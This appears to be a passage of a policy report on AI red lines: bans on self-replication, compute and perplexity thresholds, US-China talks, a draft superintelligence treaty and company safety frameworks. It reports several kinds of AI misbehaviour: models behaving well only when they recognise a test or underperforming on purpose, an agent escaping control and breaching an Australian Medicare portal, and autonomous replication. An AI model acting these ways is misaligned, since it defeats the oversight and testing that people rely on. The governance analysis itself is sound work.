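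The draft above therefore forbids a system from replicating in tests but allows the ability to do so. Any good coding assistant can learn to rent a server and install software on it, so banning the ability might ban most useful agents. But a behavioural rule is hard to verify, because testers can show that a system replicates much more easily than they can show that it never will. If a model with a true success rate of p tries to copy itself 100 times, the chance that it never succeeds is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.03. After 100 failures, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. If customers put 10,000 agents in similar situations, as many as 300 might still copy themselves. The result would be even less reliable if the model recognised the test and behaved well for its duration.

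### Proxies for superintelligence

Nobody can test for superintelligence in the same way before it exists, and a positive result afterwards would mean that someone had already crossed the line. The definition is also too vague for a treaty. "Far exceeds human ability" could mean far exceeding one expert or a whole profession working together. "AI" could mean a single model or a company's entire network of agents, which might outperform any research institute even if no single agent did. Regulators would need a measurable substitute.

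| Proxy | What regulators would measure | When they could act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of calculations used in training | Before training starts | Better methods need less of it |
| Capability tests | Performance on difficult tasks | After some training | Tests become too easy, and a model may underperform deliberately |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts unseen text | During early training | It misses abilities that a model gains later |

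Compute is the easiest to check, because large data centres are visible and a regulator can estimate the total in advance. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold in the American export rule of January 2025.

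A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes less strict. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, so regulators would have to lower the limit to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ to keep it as strict. The estimate is uncertain, and it leaves out the computing power a finished model uses to reason about a problem.

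Capability tests measure the danger more directly. A regulator could, for instance, forbid further training once a system can do an AI researcher's job without help. But scores depend on the tools testers give the system, and companies would dispute the choice of tasks.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

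Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by real text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the score depends on the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is attractive because it changes smoothly as models improve, whereas a model can fail an ordinary test for months and then suddenly pass it.

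Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. That training can make a model much better at long projects without making it better at predicting text, so a company near its perplexity limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put its money into reinforcement learning instead.

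Gaming can be as simple as changing the units. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a document, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,000 for each. If one model splits the document into 1,000 tokens, its perplexity is e¹, or about 2.7. If the other splits it into 500 longer tokens, its perplexity is e², or about 7.4. Regulators could prevent this by measuring surprise per character. Choosing the text would be harder, because it has to be secret so that nobody trains on it but available to everyone who checks a score.

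OpenAI's proposal is also not a red line, because a company could exceed each limit by convincing someone that its safeguards were good enough. The same measure could support a prohibition if governments fixed a level that no one may exceed. Either way, checking compliance would require access to companies' unreleased models, which no UN body has. As with the weapons conventions, a universal text could sensibly contain only the prohibition, and a smaller technical body could set the thresholds.

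### What the UN could do without American consent

American opposition has been consistent. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. His 2026 statement was perhaps a little milder, since he objected to where dialogue might lead rather than to dialogue itself. But the United States also voted against the Panel's members and the Russian draft.

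The veto rules out the Security Council, but the General Assembly could still recommend a ban over US opposition. It has already outvoted the United States on a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. A treaty without the United States would leave out about three-quarters of the computing power counted in the Panel's estimate.

Defenders of the Assembly can cite its resolution of October 1963, which called on all states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit before any had done so. The resolution had no legal force, but the Outer Space Treaty made the same commitment binding in 1967. An early declaration against superintelligence could similarly prepare the way for a treaty before superintelligence exists. However, the United States and the Soviet Union had both said before the 1963 vote that they had no intention of putting nuclear weapons in orbit. By contrast, American and Chinese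 companies are trying to build more capable AI as fast as they can, and several have made superintelligence their stated goal.

Governments have a better chance with the last sentence of the draft on replication. A General Assembly resolution could ask every state to make sure someone has the legal power to order a hosting company to shut down an escaped system, and to name a contact whom other governments can reach at any hour. Many developing countries would need money and training to do this, which fits the priority they gave capacity-building in Geneva. The United States might still object, but the request would not limit what American companies build.

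The Panel could support this work by publishing a brief after each serious incident, as it did after the Hugging Face incident. These briefs would only summarize what companies choose to disclose unless the Assembly gave the Panel a right to request records when it reviews the Panel's mandate in its 2027–28 session. American companies could refuse these requests unless the US government backed them, but if the Panel published the refusals, other countries would at least know which incidents no independent body had examined.

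The Security Council would become useful if the United States and China agreed on a limit, because it could then order every other state to adopt the same limit without waiting years for ratifications. Other states would probably object, as several developing countries did in 2004 when they complained that fifteen governments were legislating for the rest through Resolution 1540. They would have more reason to complain about AI, since the two countries writing the rule would have created most of the risk. A General Assembly debate before the Council voted would give other states a chance to change the text.

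## Starting with the states that build frontier AI

The United States and China host most frontier AI development, so some researchers want those two to agree on limits first and bring in other countries later. For a ban on building superintelligence, this would work better than starting at the UN, because the two could stop nearly all the training that matters today. It would help less with autonomous replication, which may not require a frontier model. Both governments have affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the US Treasury secretary says they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. But neither has agreed to any limit on developing AI. On that subject, they have promised only to talk and to warn each other about incidents.

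### Few countries have enough chips

Very few places can train a frontier model, because a developer needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips and a data centre with enough electricity to run them. The UN panel estimates that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

Skilled people are scarce too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that has long warned about superintelligence. Talent is the easiest of these resources to move, because a researcher can emigrate in a day.

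Scher and colleagues also estimate how quickly other developers would catch up under different agreements. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the others, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A bilateral deal could therefore work without the rest of the world, but not for long.

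The United States and China do not control the whole chip supply, however, so they would need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea almost from the start.

### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models weaken this argument because the best of them are about three months behind the best public closed models. A team in a third country can download such a model and start near the frontier without paying for most of the training, and a pact between two governments could not recall the copies.

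But the companies that publish the best open-weight models are Chinese and American. If both governments stopped them from publishing anything stronger, outsiders would keep the models they had but have to train the next generation themselves, with about a tenth of the computing power. So a pact would still slow the building of a superintelligence. It would be much less useful against autonomous replication, because people could keep improving the published models with better tools until some of the models could replicate on their own.

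A limit on publishing would also hurt China more, since many of its companies compete by giving their models away. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May 2026 that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint text. The talks helped prepare the nuclear statement of November 2024, but the two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for nearly two years.

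Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reopened the subject in Beijing between 13 and 15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for talks, but gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen weeks.

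On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Diplomats and science officials had run the 2024 talks, and a commentary from Fudan University expected the move to trade teams to steer the discussion towards export controls and other trade questions. Trade teams meet often, which makes the talks less likely to lapse again. But they are used to bargaining, and could trade a safety limit for better access to chips.

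Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September each government published its own list of results. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American list, and *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Xinhua, 2026) summarises the Chinese one.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI dialogue |
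| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Keeps the term "AI" |

The two texts mostly match, but their different terms could cause trouble. The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". If American officials use the term that way in a negotiation, a ban on superintelligence will sound like a ban on all AI. Any agreement would therefore need to define superintelligence for itself.

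The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His ministry still wants the UN to be the main channel, with the bilateral dialogue alongside it (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). But White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said, as he had at the UN, that the new dialogue must not drift towards global governance. China is therefore describing bilateral talks that later widen to include other countries, while the United States has accepted only the bilateral talks.

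### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said their countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports both remarks but does not mention the understanding on military operations that Bessent described the next day.

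At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that its harmful elements need careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the leaders' meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

Before the summit, Bessent had expected the November round to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, neither government had publicly confirmed that the round took place. Trump and Xi could return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in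 mid-December.

### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

Bessent wants a channel through which each government can quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. Neither government has said publicly what counts as serious, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

The two countries need a channel. A commentary from Tsinghua University warns that either country could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, for example, Beijing would have good reason to suspect an attack.

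Cold War practice suggests what the two governments have left out. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres for exchanging notifications, which had staff on duty at all hours. An AI version could be similarly short:

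> Each government will warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system from its territory is operating outside its developer's control on computers in the other country.

The words "of learning" matter because the American government could not have warned anyone about the Medicare breach until OpenAI told it. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to identify the breach, and then four more to tell Australia. The channel therefore needs a domestic law requiring companies to report such incidents quickly.

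Someone also has to answer when the other state calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. A warning about AI would probably come during a similar dispute.

The channel would not be a red line even if it worked well, because neither side has promised to stop building anything. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic and prefers narrow exchanges such as joint exercises and shared terms. These exchanges could at least give the two governments some practice before negotiating a limit.

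### The draft ban on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, published in November 2025, is a detailed attempt to write such a limit. In Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence by any means, and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The ban would last until researchers could show they knew how to build such a system safely, which might take decades.

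The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing Executive Council. The draft's goal is worldwide membership in the coalition, and other states with influence over AI development could join the council. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

Since nobody can measure superintelligence in advance, the draft limits computing power. It would forbid training with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American export rule of January 2025, and a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released that month. Companies could keep using existing models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving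 cars.

Like any fixed compute threshold, this one would become less strict as methods improved. The draft assumes a threefold improvement each year, and at that rate a training run at the legal limit would match DeepSeek-R1 after about fifteen months. A single invention can also equal years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

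The draft therefore also restricts research into more capable general AI, and universities and companies would probably resist this part most. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would encourage whistleblowers. For runs that need approval, inspectors would check that developers used only permitted methods. But a researcher can test many ideas on a few chips or work them out on paper, so this part of the ban would depend heavily on colleagues willing to report violations.

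States that stayed outside would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Members could also offer them security and access to computing for permitted uses, or threaten sanctions and visa bans. If a country still seemed to be building a superintelligence, members could take what the draft calls protective actions. Scher and colleagues write of using "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or military force.

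They thought the plan would work technically if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that better AI could make it inadequate. They wanted to stop before AI could do much AI research itself, because after that point regulators would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, so negotiators starting today would probably need both kinds of control.

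### Finding and watching the chips

The draft's system of verification has four main steps:

1. Governments find the chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and challenge inspections.
2. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
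3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory so that nobody can divert them.
4. Inspectors at each facility check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. At first they need physical access, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.

A rough calculation shows what each step has to detect. Suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, training uses half of that capacity, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment.

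| H100s in one place | Electricity | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 14 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, so a foreign intelligence service would probably notice it. The draft's limit is much harder to police. A thousand chips, costing about $31 million at the 2025 price, could reach it in just over three weeks. Many companies could afford that, and the site could look like an ordinary warehouse, so Scher and colleagues insist on finding old chips as well as tracking new ones.

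Even a good system would miss some work. A group with 16 chips could spend two weeks adapting a downloaded model without anyone's approval, and might do the same at several sites. A government could hide a larger facility underground or on a military base. China is also building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as the supply chain through Taiwan.

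It is also getting harder to tell training from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which can look much like normal customer service traffic to an inspector monitoring the chips. Training methods that need far less computing power would make chip monitoring ineffective. Monitoring is therefore a good way to delay superintelligence while training it requires huge data centres, but it is not a permanent barrier.

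### Why each side might suspect a trap

Chinese commentators doubt American motives for the talks. Some think Washington wanted them because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. The doubters can point to American policy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports.

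Americans have their own reason to be suspicious. The MIRI draft admits that it would give up the American lead, and a secret Chinese project could then overtake companies that had obeyed the rules. Inspections might also reveal commercial secrets or show a rival's armed forces which buildings to attack.

How much this matters depends on what each government believes about the danger. Let *p* be the chance that whoever builds a superintelligence loses control of it. For illustration, give a country 10 points for building one first and controlling it, −10 if its rival does so, −100 if anyone loses control, and 0 if both hold back. If the rival keeps the agreement, cheating is worth

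10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

This is negative when *p* is above about 9 per cent. A government that thinks the risk is higher than that will comply as long as its rival does. But if the rival cheats, racing is the better choice at any *p* below 1, because the danger exists either way and racing offers a chance of winning.

So the two governments need reliable verification above 9 per cent, and below that each would rather cheat whatever the other does. Different scores would move this threshold. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, close to the threshold in this example. Neither government has endorsed such a figure, and Bessent's emphasis on staying ahead suggests that the US government's working estimate is lower. The two governments may therefore have to agree on how large the risk is before they can agree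 on any limit.

### Outsiders and the use of force

Other countries would see a limit written by two powers as self-serving. The MIRI draft's ban would apply to the United States and China too, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on having nuclear weapons, which exempts five nuclear-weapon states. But the draft would preserve the American and Chinese lead. A Brazilian or Indian company could not train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, while American and Chinese companies could keep using the much larger models they already had. The two governments would also control the rules for everyone. Cai argues that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, a view many developing countries would share.

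The founders could reduce this resentment by guaranteeing outsiders access to existing models and computing power on equal terms. A promise alone might not be enough, given that the US government cut off every foreign user of two American models in June 2026.

The provision on protective actions is harder to justify. A treaty cannot impose duties on a country that has not accepted it, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop a possible weapons programme, the Council condemned the attack unanimously. A data centre would be an even more doubtful target, because outsiders cannot tell whether it is training a forbidden model or serving hospitals. Supporters can reply that if a superintelligence could kill everyone, stopping one would be self-defence. But several of the most likely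 holdouts, including India, France and Russia, have nuclear weapons, and attacking them could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent.

Chip controls are less dangerous than force and would restrain most outsiders for a time. The two powers would do better to leave force out of a first agreement, since including it would frighten away the countries they want to recruit.

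### The test ban as a precedent

The founders of a small agreement can also open it to accession, which lets other states join after the text is written. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom did this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. After years of unsuccessful talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, they finished the text in ten days in July, signed it on 5 August and opened it to all states three days later. More than 120 countries eventually joined, but any amendment needed the consent of all three founders.

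The founders succeeded partly by leaving out what they could not check. They had long disagreed about inspections for underground tests, so they banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect largely by its own means. The United States and China could similarly begin with a limit on training in the largest data centres, which satellites and electricity use can reveal, and a ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, which nobody can do in secret. Rules on small clusters and research could wait until inspectors had a way to enforce them.

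The test ban also shows the danger of recruiting too late. France and China saw it as a way to preserve the founders' lead and refused to join. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was still worthwhile, because each test it prevented meant less fallout. But a single holdout could make a ban on superintelligence fail completely, so the founders would have to bring in every other capable country before it caught up. MIRI estimates that this gives them about two years.

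## Company risk thresholds set through AI summits

Governments have agreed on hardly any limits to AI development, but a few companies have set their own since 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a larger group of developers promised to decide how much risk would be intolerable and to stay below that level. Developers can make such a promise at a summit without waiting for their governments to negotiate a treaty. But each company chooses its own limit and can later change it, as the leading ones have done. So far, summits have led companies to publish their precautions, but have not led anyone to accept a firm red line.

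### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text that the companies accepted. Its core is a procedure with four steps:

1. Assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds.
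4. Continue only if the remaining risk stays below them. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last step comes close to a red line because it requires a company to stop. But the company itself sets the threshold and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It is expected to seek its home government's input only "as appropriate". The text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly, so a company can weaken its policy without clearly breaking its commitment.

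Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Nvidia, Magic, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. No AI treaty has comparable reach among developers, but there are serious gaps. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Moonshot AI, which makes the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also not among the signatories listed in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

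At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first such agreement between countries and listed AI help with biological and chemical weapons as an example of a severe risk. China did not sign. The ministers did not set any thresholds at the summit, and no summit has agreed on any since.

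### A biological threshold in practice

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed either threshold, because neither is a test score.

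That judgement has proved difficult. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing such tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. The company also supported a large trial in a working laboratory, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

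In May 2025, Anthropic switched on a set of safeguards it calls ASL-3 for the models concerned, without waiting for proof that they were needed. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and tighter security to prevent theft of the models' weights. Approved researchers can get exemptions from the classifiers. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around its defences, and it has promised to keep protections at least this strong whatever its competitors do.

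Crossing this threshold therefore leads to a better-protected release instead of a ban. A model could be very good at helping novices make weapons and still go on sale, provided Anthropic believed the classifiers would block that help. This policy is defensible for a model that stays on the company's servers, but it would not work for an open-weight model, because users could run the weights without the classifiers.

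Anthropic mostly checks its own work. Its experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the precautions are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, see the report afterwards. The report needs their approval only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

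Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a model could automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out too much for readers to judge it. The trust can also request one. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The policy does not require any government's approval.

Other companies' thresholds are similarly loose. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels, which are also defined without numbers. A more direct approach would be to state how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a limit on how far a model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. This kind of threshold is more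 principled but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably.

### How many companies kept the promise

The companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks, which contain these thresholds, by the Paris summit in February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories. IBM and Samsung had published related documents, and the other six had published nothing that qualified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit could have led to at most nine of the 12.

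The frameworks vary greatly in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal by copying practices already in use. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept.

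These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The scoring also applies standards from much older industries to a young one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, had seven outside experts grade companies using a wider range of evidence. The last column below shows their grades for safety frameworks.

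| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | EU code of practice | Framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Signed | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Declined | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Signed the safety chapter only | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No public position | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No public position | D− |
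| DeepSeek | No | No | No public position | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Signed | F |

Earlier voluntary promises had a similar record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, each scored at least 66 per cent, while the other ten averaged about 41 per cent. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

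### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company removed that promise. It now separates the precautions it will take on its own from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone.

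Anthropic mainly argues that one company's restraint does little good if the others carry on. If twelve developers each independently run a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11.4 per cent. If one developer stops, the chance falls only to about 10.5 per cent. Anthropic adds that the most careless developers would then set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

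The company also admitted that its thresholds had not worked as planned. It had hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the biological tests were inconclusive and governments moved slowly. It thought one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report's finding that protecting model weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

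Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger an expensive pause. They also note that the pause was never unconditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still read the promise to pause as binding, and the company did not correct them.

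Some of those people felt betrayed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

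By July, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause even if their competitors did not. Anthropic is not solely responsible, because OpenAI had already added a clause about competitors to its framework in April 2025. All four companies face the same commercial pressure, which would probably have led them to weaken their promises anyway.

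Anthropic still promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it has a clear lead. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but has not yet matched their precautions itself. Neither promise would apply if Anthropic were level with a careless competitor, when a pause would be most damaging, though the company says it would still strongly consider pausing.

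When companies judge risk against their competitors, the level they accept can also rise gradually. Suppose each company accepts a new model if it is no more than 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After eight successive releases at that limit, the accepted risk would be 1.1⁸, or about 2.1 times the original level, even though every company had followed its own rule. A fixed limit for all companies would prevent this.

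### From Paris to Geneva

The later summits did not set that limit. The Paris summit in February 2025, co-chaired by France and India, gave more attention to investment, jobs, energy use and public access to AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed its declaration, which did not take up the ministers' promise to develop shared thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The companies' deadline fell at the same time as the summit, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions a civil-society tracker that checked whether they had met it.

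India made economic development the main theme of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Companies at the summit made new voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These could help countries whose languages developers have neglected, but they do not limit what anyone may build or release.

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It could contribute most to red lines by finishing the work on shared thresholds that ministers promised in 2024. It has no duty to do so, because the series has no permanent secretariat and each host chooses its own theme.

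### How the thresholds entered law

Legislators have done more than the later summits to strengthen the Seoul promises. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which requires a safety framework much like the one promised in Seoul. Signatories submit the framework to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have submitted one without publishing it.

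Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it meets the legal duties behind it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach those duties up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The law also covers foreign developers that sell in the EU, so it influences American companies in a way that a treaty among European states would not.

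California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may encourage vague wording, because a company that commits to little is less likely to violate its framework.

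*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* observes that both laws give little guidance on how to assess a risk. This leaves the most important decision, whether a model has crossed a threshold, largely to the company. Under the EU code, assessment methods should match the "state of the art", but experts do not agree on what that is. Two companies could therefore test similar models, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply.

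The reporting rules are more precise. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified on that ground. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

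OpenAI's own rules would not have filled the gap either. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, sixteen days before the agent broke into the Australian portal. After identifying the breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia, nearly twice California's limit.

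### A limit agreed among the laboratories

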